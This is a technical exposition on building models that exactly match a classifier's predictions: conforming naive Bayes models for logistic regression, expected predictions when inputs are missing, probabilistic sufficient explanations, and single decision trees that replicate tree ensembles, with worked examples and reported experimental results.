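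p^(−N) × the product over i of aᵢ^(−Nᵢ) × a′ᵢ^(−(N − Nᵢ))

The fit uses only N and the counts Nᵢ from the data. Two datasets with the same counts therefore lead to the same surrogate, even if the features always occur together in one and never do in the other.

The best conforming model reproduces each feature's overall frequency exactly, because the conforming models form an exponential family and maximum-likelihood fitting in such a family matches these frequencies. In the first set of ten records above, feature 1 equals 1 in 60% of records and feature 2 in 50%. The best conforming model has p ≈ 0.52, a₁ ≈ 0.83, b₁ ≈ 0.35, a₂ ≈ 0.48 and b₂ ≈ 0.53. It gives the four inputs probabilities of 0.29, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, compared with observed shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

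The fit is close, but the naive Bayes model can get correlations between features badly wrong. Two features with positive weights are both more common in the positive class, so a conforming model must make them occur together more often than chance, and it must make features whose weights have opposite signs occur together less often. The classifier's weights therefore determine the signs of the correlations, and more data cannot change them.

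This matters for categorical answers that the user has split into yes-or-no features. Suppose a form asks whether an applicant rents, owns a home or lives with parents, and the logistic regression gives positive weights to "owns a home" and "lives with parents". No applicant ticks both boxes, but in every conforming naive Bayes model, applicants who tick one are more likely to tick the other. The model's class probabilities still match the logistic regression's exactly for every completed form.

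A feature that never varies causes a different problem. If it equals 0 in every record, the likelihood keeps rising as the model's probability of a 1 for that feature shrinks towards zero. A geometric program requires positive variables, so the probability cannot equal zero and there is no best solution. Removing the feature before fitting avoids this, but then the surrogate covers only inputs where the feature equals 0.

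### More than two classes

With K classes, let vₖ be the constant in the softmax score for class k, and let wₖᵢ be that score's weight on feature i. The surrogate only has to match the ratio of each class's probability to class 0's, which in the logistic regression is e^(score of class k − score of class 0).

The naive Bayes model stores a probability pₖ for each class and, within each class, the probabilities aₖᵢ and a′ₖᵢ that feature i equals 1 and 0. The ratio for the naive Bayes model is pₖ/p₀ multiplied by one term per feature, aₖᵢ/a₀ᵢ or a′ₖᵢ/a′₀ᵢ. This is the two-class calculation again, with class k as the positive class and class 0 as the negative one. Comparing the all-zero input, and then the inputs with a single 1, gives these constraints for every class k from 1 to K − 1:

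e^(wₖᵢ − w₀ᵢ) × (a′ₖᵢ × a₀ᵢ)/(aₖᵢ × a′₀ᵢ) = 1, for each feature i

e^(vₖ − v₀) × (p₀/pₖ) × the product over i of (a′₀ᵢ/a′ₖᵢ) = 1

In Khosravi and colleagues' appendix, an intermediate ratio has minus signs in its exponents that don't fit the appendix's own definition of softmax, but the final constraints are the ones above. The appendix also lists the condition on the sum of aₖᵢ and a′ₖᵢ only for classes 1 and up, although class 0 needs it too. The solver again treats all the sums as inequalities.

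For example, suppose the classes are "repay", "late" and "default", and a yes-or-no feature for high debt has weights of 0, 1 and 3. If the user decides that 20% of people who repay have high debt, their odds of having it are 0.25. The constraints multiply those odds by e for "late" and by e³ for "default", which gives 0.68 and 5.02. In the conforming model, about 40% of late payers and 83% of defaulters therefore have high debt.

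The number of free parameters doesn't depend on the number of classes. With K classes and n features, the naive Bayes model has K − 1 parameters for the classes and K × n for the features. Matching the logistic regression imposes (K − 1) × (n + 1) constraints, which leaves n parameters free. For example, three classes and 30 features give 92 parameters and 62 constraints, so 30 parameters are free.

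### Which classifiers have a conforming model

Khosravi and colleagues' program works only with yes-or-no features. For their experiments, they split each categorical feature into several yes-or-no features and cut each numerical feature at a threshold near its mean. If a lender's logistic regression uses income in euros, a surrogate that receives only "above average" or "not above average" can't match it, because two applicants with different incomes can have the same converted record. For the two models to match, the logistic regression has to use the converted features too.

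For numerical features, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that the log-odds are linear if the features follow a Gaussian distribution in each class, with different means but the same variances and covariances. With one feature, class means m₁ and m₀ and a shared variance s², the weight is (m₁ − m₀)/s². If the classes have different variances, the log-odds also contain an x² term, which an ordinary logistic regression can't match. The textbook adds that equal covariances are sufficient but not necessary, since other distributions can also produce linear log-odds. Khosravi and colleagues leave real-valued features to future work.

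The method also depends on a matched pair of model families, and for pairs beyond naive Bayes, the main difficulty is getting valid probabilities. Exponentiating the weights of a logistic regression gives positive numbers, but they generally don't add up to 1, and rescaling them separately could change the predictions. Roos, Wettig and colleagues (2005), in *On Discriminative Bayesian Network Classifiers and Logistic Regression*, solve this for a range of Bayesian networks, which are joint distributions whose arrow diagrams show which variables depend directly on which others. They multiply the exponentiated weights together and rescale the product once, so that it sums to 1 over all inputs and classes. This multiplies the value for every class by the same constant, so the class probabilities don't change.

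Roos and colleagues prove that the rescaled product still fits the network's diagram if any two variables with arrows to the same third variable are themselves linked. Naive Bayes satisfies this condition, and so does tree-augmented naive Bayes, in which each feature can depend on one other feature as well as on the class. The corresponding logistic regression has weights for combinations of linked features. Roos and colleagues also prove that for some networks that violate the condition, no logistic regression can represent the same set of class probabilities.

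A classifier outside these families may have no conforming naive Bayes model at all. Varando and colleagues give an exact criterion for categorical features and two classes, provided that no probability is 0 or 1. A conforming naive Bayes model exists if and only if the classifier's log-odds are a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. With yes-or-no features, this means that for every pair of features, with the others held fixed, the log-odds f must satisfy

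f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

The logistic regression in the example passes, because both sides equal about −0.28. A classifier that returns 0.9 when both features equal 1, and 0.5 otherwise, fails. Its log-odds are about 2.2 for (1, 1) and zero for the other three inputs, so the two sides are about 2.2 and 0. No naive Bayes model conforms with this classifier, but a tree-augmented model can conform with it, because it can link the two features. For more complicated diagrams, Varando and colleagues prove a similar criterion in which the terms can depend on groups of features that are all linked to one another.

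Matching only the labels is easier. As *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013) recounts, Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that naive Bayes with yes-or-no features separates two classes with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in more dimensions. If a hyperplane can reproduce a classifier's labels, so can some logistic regression and a naive Bayes model that conforms to it.

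This method covers some classifiers that don't look linear. For example, a lender might refuse everyone without a job and every employed applicant with both a past default and high debts. If an applicant gets two points for having no job, one for a past default and one for high debts, the lender refuses exactly those with two points or more. A logistic regression for "refuse" with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a constant of −1.5 therefore gives the right label for every applicant. Its probabilities are arbitrary, since doubling all four numbers would change them but leave every label the same.

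No such scoring system exists for a classifier that returns 1 when two features differ and 0 when they are the same. The system would need w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂ to be positive, so their sum, 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, would be positive. It would also need w₀ and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ to be negative, making the same sum negative. *A new class of generative classifiers based on staged tree models* (2020) reports a test on a ten-feature version of this problem, called parity, with 200 training examples. Naive Bayes mislabelled more than 40% of 10,000 test cases, while a staged tree, a joint distribution that can represent such rules, labelled 90% of them correctly.

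If the family of joint distributions is unrestricted, every classifier that returns probabilities has a conforming one. The user can choose any distribution over the inputs and split each input's probability between the classes in the proportions the classifier gives. For an arbitrary classifier on the 30-question survey, storing the result as a table would take more than a billion entries. Naive Bayes needs 61 numbers, which is enough only because the logistic regression it has to match is equally simple.

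## Using a matching model when inputs are missing

A logistic regression needs a value for every feature. If an applicant leaves a question blank, the formula has nothing to multiply by that question's weight. A conforming naive Bayes model can still return a probability, because it describes how likely each possible answer to the blank question is.

### Averaging predictions instead of inputs

The usual remedy is imputation, which means filling each gap with a plausible value such as the feature's average. Khosravi and colleagues average the classifier's outputs instead. Let y be the observed values and m one possible set of values for the missing features. The expected prediction is

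E(y) = the sum over all m of P(m | y) × F(y, m)

To calculate the classifier's expected prediction for an incomplete application directly, a lender would fill in the missing answers in every possible way, run the classifier on each version, and average the results, weighting each by how likely that version is given the answers the applicant did provide.

For a logistic regression, the expected prediction differs from the prediction you get by filling in a missing input with its average. Suppose a loan applicant doesn't say whether they have a job. Their log-odds of repaying are 4 with a job and 0 without one, and half of the applicants with the same other answers have a job. The classifier would output 0.98 or 0.50, so the expected prediction is 0.74. Filling in the average value of 0.5 for the job input gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

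Filling in averages can give a different probability from averaging the predictions because of Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends downwards, its height at the average input is greater than its average height. The logistic function bends downwards where the log-odds are positive and upwards where they are negative. Filling in averages therefore gives too high a probability if every completion has positive log-odds, and too low a probability if every completion has negative log-odds. If the completions fall on both sides of zero, the two methods can even give different labels. With log-odds of 6 for the 30% who have a job and −2 for the rest, filling in the average gives a probability of 0.60, but the expected prediction is 0.38. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only for simple models, such as a linear function of independent features.

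Even a good guess at a missing value can make a classifier's prediction wrong. *Joints in Random Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) gives an example in which the class is 1 whenever feature 2 differs by more than a tiny amount from its expected value given feature 1. If feature 2 is missing, a good imputation method fills in exactly that expected value, so the classifier always returns 0 and is almost always wrong.

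If the classifier's probabilities and the distribution of inputs are both correct, the expected prediction is the true probability of the class given the observed values. This assumes that whether a value is missing is uninformative, which is false if, for example, people with low incomes tend to skip the question about income. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) allows for this by counting which values are missing as part of the evidence. *Amortized Variational Inference for Logistic Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) estimates such a probability by drawing random values for the missing inputs.

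### Why the exact average is hard to compute

If 18 of the 30 answers on a yes-or-no questionnaire are missing, there are 262,144 ways to complete it, and every further blank doubles the number. Khosravi and colleagues show that an efficient general method for computing a classifier's average output over the possible completions is unlikely. If the classifier checks whether the inputs satisfy a logical formula, its average output under a uniform distribution gives the number of solutions to the formula. Computing the average is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting such solutions. The problem is #P-hard even for a classifier that returns the value of one feature, when the inputs follow an arbitrary probabilistic graphical model.

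Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the expected prediction is NP-hard even for a logistic regression under an arbitrary naive Bayes distribution. Their proof multiplies the classifier's log-odds by a large number, which pushes every output close to 0 or 1. The average output is then close to the probability that the classifier predicts the positive label, and other researchers had already shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether this probability exceeds a given value.

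Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) strengthened the result in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* by proving that the average output of a logistic regression is #P-hard to compute even when every input is equally likely. By contrast, the average output of a decision tree is easy to compute when the features are independent, because each input follows exactly one path and the paths' contributions add up. The same is true of forests that average their trees' outputs. When the features are independent, computing the average output is also exactly as hard as computing SHAP scores, a popular measure of each feature's influence on a prediction.

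These results concern exact answers, and good estimates are much easier to get. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a standard bound, which implies that the average prediction over about 18,400 random completions is within 0.01 of the true average with 95% confidence, however many features are missing. Completions are easy to draw from a naive Bayes model, so a lender could pair its logistic regression with any such model and estimate the expected prediction by sampling.

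### How a conforming model gives the exact answer

In a conforming model, the distribution that describes the inputs also contains the classifier, because P(c | y, m) = F(y, m) for every completion. The expected prediction is therefore

the sum over all m of P(m | y) × P(c | y, m) = P(c | y)

In naive Bayes this needs no sum over completions. Within each class, the probabilities of a missing feature's two values add up to 1, so its term drops out of the product. What remains is

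odds of c given y = p/(1 − p) × one ratio for each observed feature

The ratios are the same as those in the previous section for complete inputs. With 12 answers on the questionnaire, the calculation takes 12 ratios rather than 262,144 completions. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness theorem, because the theorem covers every pairing of a logistic regression with a naive Bayes model, and a conforming model only has to handle the one logistic regression it was built to match.

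The formula also shows that the method is closer to imputation than it looks. When there are two classes, leaving out feature i has the same effect as filling in the fixed value

tᵢ = ln((1 − bᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ))/wᵢ

which lies between 0 and 1 whenever the weight wᵢ isn't zero. In model P₁ from the previous section, this value is 0.56 for feature 1, whose average is 0.55. One would expect the best value to depend on the applicant's other answers. Here it doesn't, because the classifier's weights dictate how the features of a conforming model vary together.

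Each pattern of missing answers therefore has its own logistic regression, with the original weights for the observed features and a new constant. This simple form comes from the naive Bayes assumption. For Gaussian features, *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) reports that the best predictor for a given pattern is only approximately logistic, staying within about 0.04 of a logistic function.

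### Three exact matches with different answers

Models that match the classifier on every complete input can still give different predictions for an incomplete one. P₁, P₂ and a third model, P₃, all conform with the two-feature logistic regression from the previous section. P₃ has p = 32/49 ≈ 0.65, a₁ = 0.95, b₁ = 57/85 ≈ 0.67, a₂ = 0.45 and b₂ = 0.5. Suppose feature 2 equals 1 and feature 1 is missing.

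| Model | Share with feature 1 = 1, among inputs with feature 2 = 1 | Expected prediction | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 54% | 0.47 | negative |
| P₂ | 30% | 0.36 | negative |
| P₃ | 85% | 0.63 | positive |

The classifier returns 0.71 if feature 1 equals 1 and 0.20 if it equals 0. Every expected prediction is a weighted average of these two numbers, and the models differ only in the weights. A user can build a conforming model with any expected prediction between 0.20 and 0.71 by choosing a₁ close to 0 or 1.

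Data on the inputs can help choose among the conforming models. In the previous section, two sets of ten records favoured different models. The best conforming model for the first set gives an expected prediction of 0.499, and the best one for the second gives 0.354. But these predictions depend on the naive Bayes assumption as well as the data. Averaging the classifier's outputs over the records in which feature 2 equals 1 gives 0.505 for the first set and 0.372 for the second. The differences are small, but the one for the first set is enough to change the label.

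### Tests with randomly removed inputs

Khosravi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets: small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small images of clothing (Fashion), forest types, census incomes and DNA sequences. They trained a logistic regression on complete data, fitted a conforming naive Bayes model to it, and removed features from the test cases at random. They compared the results with those of four imputation methods, which filled the gaps with each feature's minimum, maximum, mean or median.

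A lower average cross-entropy means a closer match to the logistic regression's original predictions. The weighted F1 score measures correctness, and higher is better. For each class, it combines the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class's actual members that the model finds. The table compares the conforming model with the best imputation method in each case.

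| Dataset | Features missing | Cross-entropy, conforming | Cross-entropy, best imputation | F1, conforming | F1, best imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | 20% | 12.6 | 12.8 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Forest types | 60% | 18.9 | 20.7 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| Forest types | 80% | 25.8 | 29.4 | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| Census incomes | 20% | 33.6 | 34.1 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Census incomes | 60% | 41.2 | 44.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
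| Census incomes | 80% | 46.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| DNA sequences | 20% | 69.1 | 69.2 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| DNA sequences | 60% | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.6 | 66.2 |
| DNA sequences | 80% | 94.0 | 92.0 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

The conforming model usually did better, and on both image datasets its predictions were consistently the most accurate and the closest to the original predictions. With 20% of features missing, its advantage in the table is small, which is expected because with two classes the method amounts to choosing better fill-in values.

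The conforming model did worse than imputation in three of the cases shown. On the DNA data, mean or median imputation stayed closer to the original predictions when 60% or 80% of the features were missing. If the model's distribution of inputs were correct, no method using the same observed features could have a lower cross-entropy on average, so these results suggest that naive Bayes describes DNA sequences poorly. The conforming model still classified many more of the sequences correctly. On the census data with 80% of the features missing, the conforming model stayed closer to the logistic regression's predictions, but filling in minimum or maximum values gave a better F1 score.

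Khosravi and colleagues also trained an ordinary naive Bayes model on the true labels. With complete inputs, the logistic regression was more accurate than this model on every dataset except DNA. The conforming model stayed more accurate only until about 40% of the features were missing. A user who expects most features to be missing, and who doesn't need to reproduce an existing classifier, may do better with the ordinary model.

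### Explanations that keep only the necessary inputs

Expected predictions can also help explain a decision by showing which features it did not need. Khosravi and colleagues call a feature of a given input supporting if hiding it would weaken the prediction or leave it unchanged, and opposing if hiding it would strengthen the prediction. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of supporting features that, together with all the opposing ones, keeps the expected prediction on the same side of the threshold.

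These sets are easy to find in a conforming naive Bayes model. Each observed feature adds the logarithm of its ratio to the log-odds. For a positive decision, the user can therefore start with the opposing features and add the supporting ones, from largest to smallest, until the total is positive.

For the input where both features equal 1, the explanation under P₁ is "feature 1 equals 1", because without that feature the expected prediction falls from 0.71 to 0.47. Under P₃ the expected prediction falls only to 0.63, so no feature is needed to support the decision and the explanation is empty. Both models match the classifier exactly, so the explanation depends on the assumed population as well as on the classifier.

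Khosravi and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 3s. For one correctly labelled 5, the explanation included white pixels tracing part of the 5 and black pixels where a 3 would have been white. For a 3 that the classifier had mistaken for a 5, the white pixels in the explanation looked like a 5. Ranking pixels by weight alone gives different explanations, because a weight measures the effect of flipping a pixel rather than hiding it. The examples are plausible, but they didn't test whether the explanations help people.

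#### Adding a guarantee

An expected prediction above the threshold doesn't mean that the label would usually stay the same. Under P₁, when only feature 2 is known, the label is positive for 54% of completions, although the expected prediction is 0.47. Researchers call the 54% figure the same-decision probability, which is the probability that the classifier would return the same label with the hidden features drawn at random from the distribution.

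Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, wanted explanations with a high same-decision probability, but this is NP-hard to compute even for naive Bayes. They therefore look for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction, and break ties in favour of the set of values that is most common. This also gives a guarantee. If T is the threshold, E the expected prediction and U the highest output the classifier could give once the chosen features are fixed, then for a positive decision

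same-decision probability ≥ (E − T)/(U − T)

This is because each completion with a negative label contributes less than T to the average, and each of the others contributes at most U. If T is 0.5, U is 0.95 and E is 0.86, the label stays the same for at least 80% of completions.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, a later method from the researchers who created LIME. Anchors tests altered copies of the input to find conditions under which the label rarely changes. For boosted tree ensembles that separated 3s from 5s, they set Anchors to find explanations with a same-decision probability of 95%. That probability averaged only 66% when they measured it on completions drawn from their own model of the images. Their explanations of the same size averaged 86%, and ones with ten pixels averaged 99%. The comparison favours their method because it used that same model of the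 images to choose the pixels. On census data, Anchors did as well as their method, at 98% against 97%, with about two features per explanation.

In the census test, explanations that guarantee the label for every completion needed 4.3 of 11 features on average, whereas two features were enough for an average same-decision probability of 95%. The difference is much larger in an example by Subercaseaux and colleagues. A linear classifier has 1,000 features that are each 0 or 1, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1, and returns "yes" if the weighted total is at least 1,250. If every feature equals 1, an explanation that guarantees the label needs 251 features. The heavy feature alone leads to the same label with a probability of at least 99.9999% if each of the others is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

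#### What later work found about the cost

Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that nearly minimal explanations of this kind can be found quickly for linear models. Their method ranks the features by how much each helps the decision and adds them in that order, using sampling to check whether the probability is high enough. It allows a small tolerance around the target because someone refused a loan won't care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants. The proof assumes that hidden features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is rarely true of applicants' data.

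No comparable method is likely for decision trees, even though people usually consider them readable. A feature's importance in a tree can depend on which other features the explanation includes, so ranking features one at a time doesn't work. Revealing another feature can also make an explanation worse. In P₁ the label is positive exactly when feature 1 equals 1, which is true of 55% of all inputs but only 54% of those where feature 2 equals 1. Adding "feature 2 equals 1" to an empty explanation therefore lowers its same-decision probability.

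Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that this difficulty disappears for explanations of a model's overall behaviour, because revealing a feature never lowers the same-decision probability averaged over all inputs. They can then find, in reasonable time, a set of features from which none can be removed. This works for decision trees with independent features, and for neural networks if a fixed dataset serves as the distribution. For a single input, the same task is NP-hard. These results all concern explanations that select features, whereas *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) studies probabilistic guarantees for short linear formulas and points out that the hardness results for sets of features don't automatically carry over.

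### Matching models beyond naive Bayes

A conforming naive Bayes model can match a classifier only if the classifier's log-odds are a sum of separate terms for each feature. Probabilistic circuits are joint distributions that can represent more complicated patterns. A circuit computes an input's probability through layers of products, which combine unrelated groups of features, and weighted sums, which combine alternative cases. Missing inputs are easy to handle because the circuit only has to sum them out in its lowest layer.

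In *Learning Logistic Circuits*, Liang and Van den Broeck (2019) describe the matching classifiers, called logistic circuits. A logistic circuit has the same kind of wiring as a probabilistic circuit, but it adds up the weights on the connections that an input activates and converts the total to a probability. They prove that if a probabilistic circuit has one half for each of two classes, and the halves have identical wiring, then some logistic circuit gives exactly the same class probabilities. Each of its weights is the logarithm of the ratio between the corresponding probabilities in the two halves. This extends the link between naive Bayes and logistic regression, but only from a distribution to its classifier. Someone who already has a trained classifier needs to find a distribution that matches it.

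These circuits are also very hard to read. On handwritten digits, logistic circuits were 99.4% accurate, compared with 85.3% for logistic regression, but they used about 182,000 parameters.

The distribution and the classifier can also be two separate circuits, and the distribution doesn't have to match the classifier's predictions. In *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019) compute exact average predictions for circuits that predict a number, such as an insurance cost. Both circuits must divide the features into groups in the same way; otherwise the problem is #P-hard. In one model of insurance costs, the average prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, while the averages for women and men differed by only $974. The method can also compute averages for groups too small to study in the data, such as two they examined that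 had only three or four matching records.

Converting the circuit's total to a class probability makes the exact calculation NP-hard again, even when the two circuits divide the features the same way. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues approximate it with the first terms of a Taylor series. In their tests on images, even the simplest version was more accurate than imputation. But if the series is centred on the average total, the simplest version applies the logistic function to that average, which brings back the error that Jensen's inequality describes.

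#### Joint distributions from random forests

Correia and colleagues convert each tree of a random forest that is already in use into a joint distribution. They replace each test with a sum over its branches, weighted by the share of training records that took each branch, and give each leaf a distribution over the inputs that reach it. If that distribution treats the class as independent of the features within the leaf, the converted tree returns the original tree's class probabilities for every complete input to which it gives a positive probability. Averaging the converted trees' class probabilities then reproduces the forest's probabilities exactly.

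Suppose 80 training records satisfy the first test in a tree, and a second test, on feature 1, splits them into two leaves of 40. The probability of class 1 is 1 in one leaf and 0.75 in the other. If feature 1 is missing and the observed values are equally common in both leaves, the model returns the average, 0.875.

On 21 datasets with 30% of the inputs missing, the simpler version of these generative forests was more accurate than nearest-neighbour imputation on 15, with an average gain of about 0.6 percentage points. It was less accurate on some datasets, including one of DNA sequences, where it scored 87.4% against 89.3% for imputation. Correia and colleagues report an average gain of more than 3% when they vary the share of missing values, which suggests the method helps most when many values are missing.

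Each tree in a generative forest has its own distribution over inputs, so the forest isn't a single joint distribution. When values are missing, the forest averages the trees' predictions, each made under a different distribution. Correia and colleagues also tried combining the trees into one distribution, which was slightly less accurate. That version gives more weight to trees that assign the input a higher probability, so its class probabilities generally differ from the original forest's even when no input is missing. Neither version is easier to read than the original forest, because both keep all 100 trees and add a distribution to every leaf.

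## Turning a tree ensemble into one identical decision tree

Whereas a generative forest keeps every tree of the original, *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* describes how to replace the whole ensemble with one decision tree. Vidal and Schiffer look for the smallest tree T that satisfies

label from T for x = label from the ensemble for x, for every possible input x

The "smallest" tree can mean the one with the fewest leaves or the one with the least depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. The tree only has to match the ensemble's labels. The ensemble's label is the class with the most votes, weighted if some trees count more than others, and ties go to the lower-numbered class.

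Many classifiers have no conforming naive Bayes model, but every tree ensemble has a decision tree that makes identical predictions. However, that tree may be enormous.

### Cells and regions

Suppose an ensemble has three trees with one test each. The first votes A if x₁ ≤ 2, the second votes A if x₂ ≤ 1, and the third votes A if x₁ ≤ 4. Each tree votes B otherwise. Together they use two thresholds on x₁ and one on x₂, which divide the inputs into six boxes called cells. The table shows the majority label in each cell, with the votes for A and B in brackets.

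| | x₁ ≤ 2 | 2 < x₁ ≤ 4 | x₁ > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 1 | A (3–0) | A (2–1) | B (1–2) |
| x₂ > 1 | A (2–1) | B (1–2) | B (0–3) |

Any two inputs in the same cell give the same result on every test, so each tree votes the same way on both. For example, (2.1, 0.3) and (3.9, −50) both get two votes for A and one for B. A single tree that uses only these three thresholds is also constant within each cell, so if it matches the ensemble on one input per cell, it matches on every input. This requires both models to treat inputs on a threshold alike, so x₁ = 2 must also count as "at most 2" in the new tree.

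Thresholds that the ensemble doesn't use can't make the tree any smaller. Suppose an exact tree tests whether x₁ ≤ 3. Before running the tree, we can replace each input's x₁ with a fixed value from the same interval, say 1, 2.5 or 5. The labels stay correct because the replacement never moves an input to another cell. But the test x₁ ≤ 3 now separates 1 and 2.5 from 5, exactly as x₁ ≤ 4 would, so the tree could use the ensemble's threshold of 4 instead.

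A region is a box made of one or more neighbouring cells, such as all inputs with x₁ ≤ 4. A feature with h thresholds has h + 1 intervals and (h + 1)(h + 2)/2 runs of one or more adjacent intervals. Multiplying these counts across the features gives 3 × 2 = 6 cells and 6 × 3 = 18 regions in this example. Nine features with five thresholds each already produce about 10 million cells and 794 billion regions.

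### Finding the smallest tree

Let D(R) be the depth of the shallowest exact tree for a region R. If every cell in R has the same label, one leaf is enough and D(R) = 0. Otherwise the tree must begin with a test that splits R into two smaller regions, and

D(R) = the minimum over all possible splits of 1 + max(D(one side), D(other side))

In the example, there are three possible first tests.

| First test | Depth needed if true | Depth needed if false | Total depth |
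|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ ≤ 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ ≤ 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If x₂ ≤ 1, the labels from left to right are A, A, B, and testing x₁ ≤ 4 separates them. If x₂ > 1, they are A, B, B, and testing x₁ ≤ 2 separates them. Starting with x₁ ≤ 2 puts only A on the left, but leaves a two-by-two block with one A and three Bs on the right. Any split of that block leaves one half with both labels, so the block needs a tree of depth 2.

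The best tree therefore tests x₂ first and has depth 2 and four leaves. The best trees that start with x₁ also have four leaves but are deeper. A tree that also had to reproduce the vote counts would need six leaves here, because no two neighbouring cells have the same count.

Vidal and Schiffer turn the recursion into a dynamic program, which stores the answer for each region so that it solves each one at most once. For example, the region with x₁ > 2 and x₂ ≤ 1 comes up whether the tree splits on x₁ or x₂ first. The program also uses the stored answers to detect regions with only one label. A region has a single label if both of its halves have that same label, so the program doesn't have to check every cell again.

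The program can also stop its search early. A region needs a tree at least as deep as any smaller region inside it does, since any tree that works for the larger region also works for the smaller one. In the example, the region x₁ ≤ 4 needs depth 2, so the whole space needs at least depth 2, and the program can stop once it finds a tree of that depth.

The other property allows a binary search over each feature's thresholds. Raising the threshold enlarges the lower side of the split and shrinks the upper side. If the lower side already needs at least as much depth as the upper side, a higher threshold can't improve the result, so the program can skip all the higher ones. If a feature has nine thresholds, the program tries at most four.

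This shortcut doesn't work for minimising the number of leaves, because the total is the sum of the leaves on both sides. A higher threshold might add two leaves to the lower side but remove five from the upper side, so the program has to try the thresholds one by one, which makes it much slower.

### Depth, size and computational difficulty

The smallest tree that matches the ensemble's predictions has a depth of at most the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees. Murtovi and colleagues build a matching tree within this limit by attaching each tree to the leaves of the previous one.

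Some ensembles need a single tree that reaches the depth limit, which is the sum of the original trees' depths. Suppose three trees each vote to approve a loan only if the applicant meets a different requirement, and two more trees always vote to refuse. Approval needs three of the five votes, so the ensemble approves only applicants who meet all three requirements. A single tree that makes the same predictions must test all three before approving anyone, so its depth is at least 3. The original depths also add up to 3, because the first three trees have depth 1 and the other two have depth 0.

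Vidal and Schiffer use a similar ensemble to prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard. They start from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all k clauses of a logical formula. An example of a clause is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". They build one tree per clause, which votes "true" if the input satisfies that clause, and add k − 1 trees that always vote "false". The majority is "true" only when all k clauses hold. The smallest identical tree is therefore a single leaf labelled "false" if no input satisfies the formula, and otherwise contains a leaf labelled "true". A fast algorithm for finding the smallest tree would thus also solve 3-SAT quickly.

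The same construction shows that checking a finished surrogate is NP-hard, because deciding whether a single "false" leaf matches this ensemble amounts to solving the formula. Vidal and Ferry point out that comparing two single trees, by contrast, is easy. A program can take each pair of leaves, one from each tree, and check whether any input could reach both. The trees make identical predictions if the labels match in every pair that some input could reach.

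Some ensembles can't be turned into a readable single tree, even with unlimited computing power. For example, an ensemble of 29 trees that each test a different yes-or-no question and vote according to the answer has 58 leaves. A single tree that makes the same predictions must keep testing until one side has 15 votes. The order of the questions doesn't affect the tree's size because every vote counts equally. The tree needs a leaf for each sequence of votes that ends when one side reaches 15, which makes 155,117,520 leaves.

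*On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) cites a general lower bound by Kumano and Akutsu on the number of nodes needed for such votes. For one tree and n questions, the bound grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. The paper also shows that removing only a few trees requires far fewer nodes. If the ensemble shrinks from n trees to n − 2, the same vote needs at most on the order of n² nodes per tree. For ensembles whose trees have more than one test, the paper's method for reducing the number of trees allows a small share of errors.

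A decision diagram needs only 225 tests for the 29-question vote, because branches with the same running count can rejoin. A tree can't merge branches, so it has to repeat the remaining tests on each of them. *Large Random Forests* (2019) builds such diagrams by adding one tree of the forest at a time. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) finds that a single tree may need exponentially more tests than an ensemble even when it only has to classify a training set, not copy the ensemble exactly.

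### Results on six datasets

Vidal and Schiffer tested the method on six datasets for which a small forest was clearly more accurate than an ordinary decision tree. They divided each numerical feature into ten levels and trained ten forests per dataset, each on a different 90% of the data. Each forest had ten trees with a maximum depth of three. The table gives averages over the ten forests.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree, least depth: leaves | Exact tree, fewest leaves: leaves |
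|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 |

On the pulsar data, the leaf-minimal tree has about 12 leaves, so a person could read the entire classifier. On the reoffending and credit data, it also has fewer leaves than the forest. But on the breast cancer data it has 890 leaves, more than the 683 records in the dataset. The tree's size also varies between forests for the same task. For credit risk, it ranges from 4 to 107 leaves.

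The exact trees were much shallower than the theoretical limit of 30 for an ensemble of ten trees of depth three. The depth-minimal trees had an average depth of 9.3, and the leaf-minimal ones 11.8. Minimising depth alone is a poor way to get a readable tree, because it limits only the longest path and allows unnecessary tests elsewhere. Minimising depth first, and then the number of leaves at that depth, reduced the average from 567.0 leaves to 266.4.

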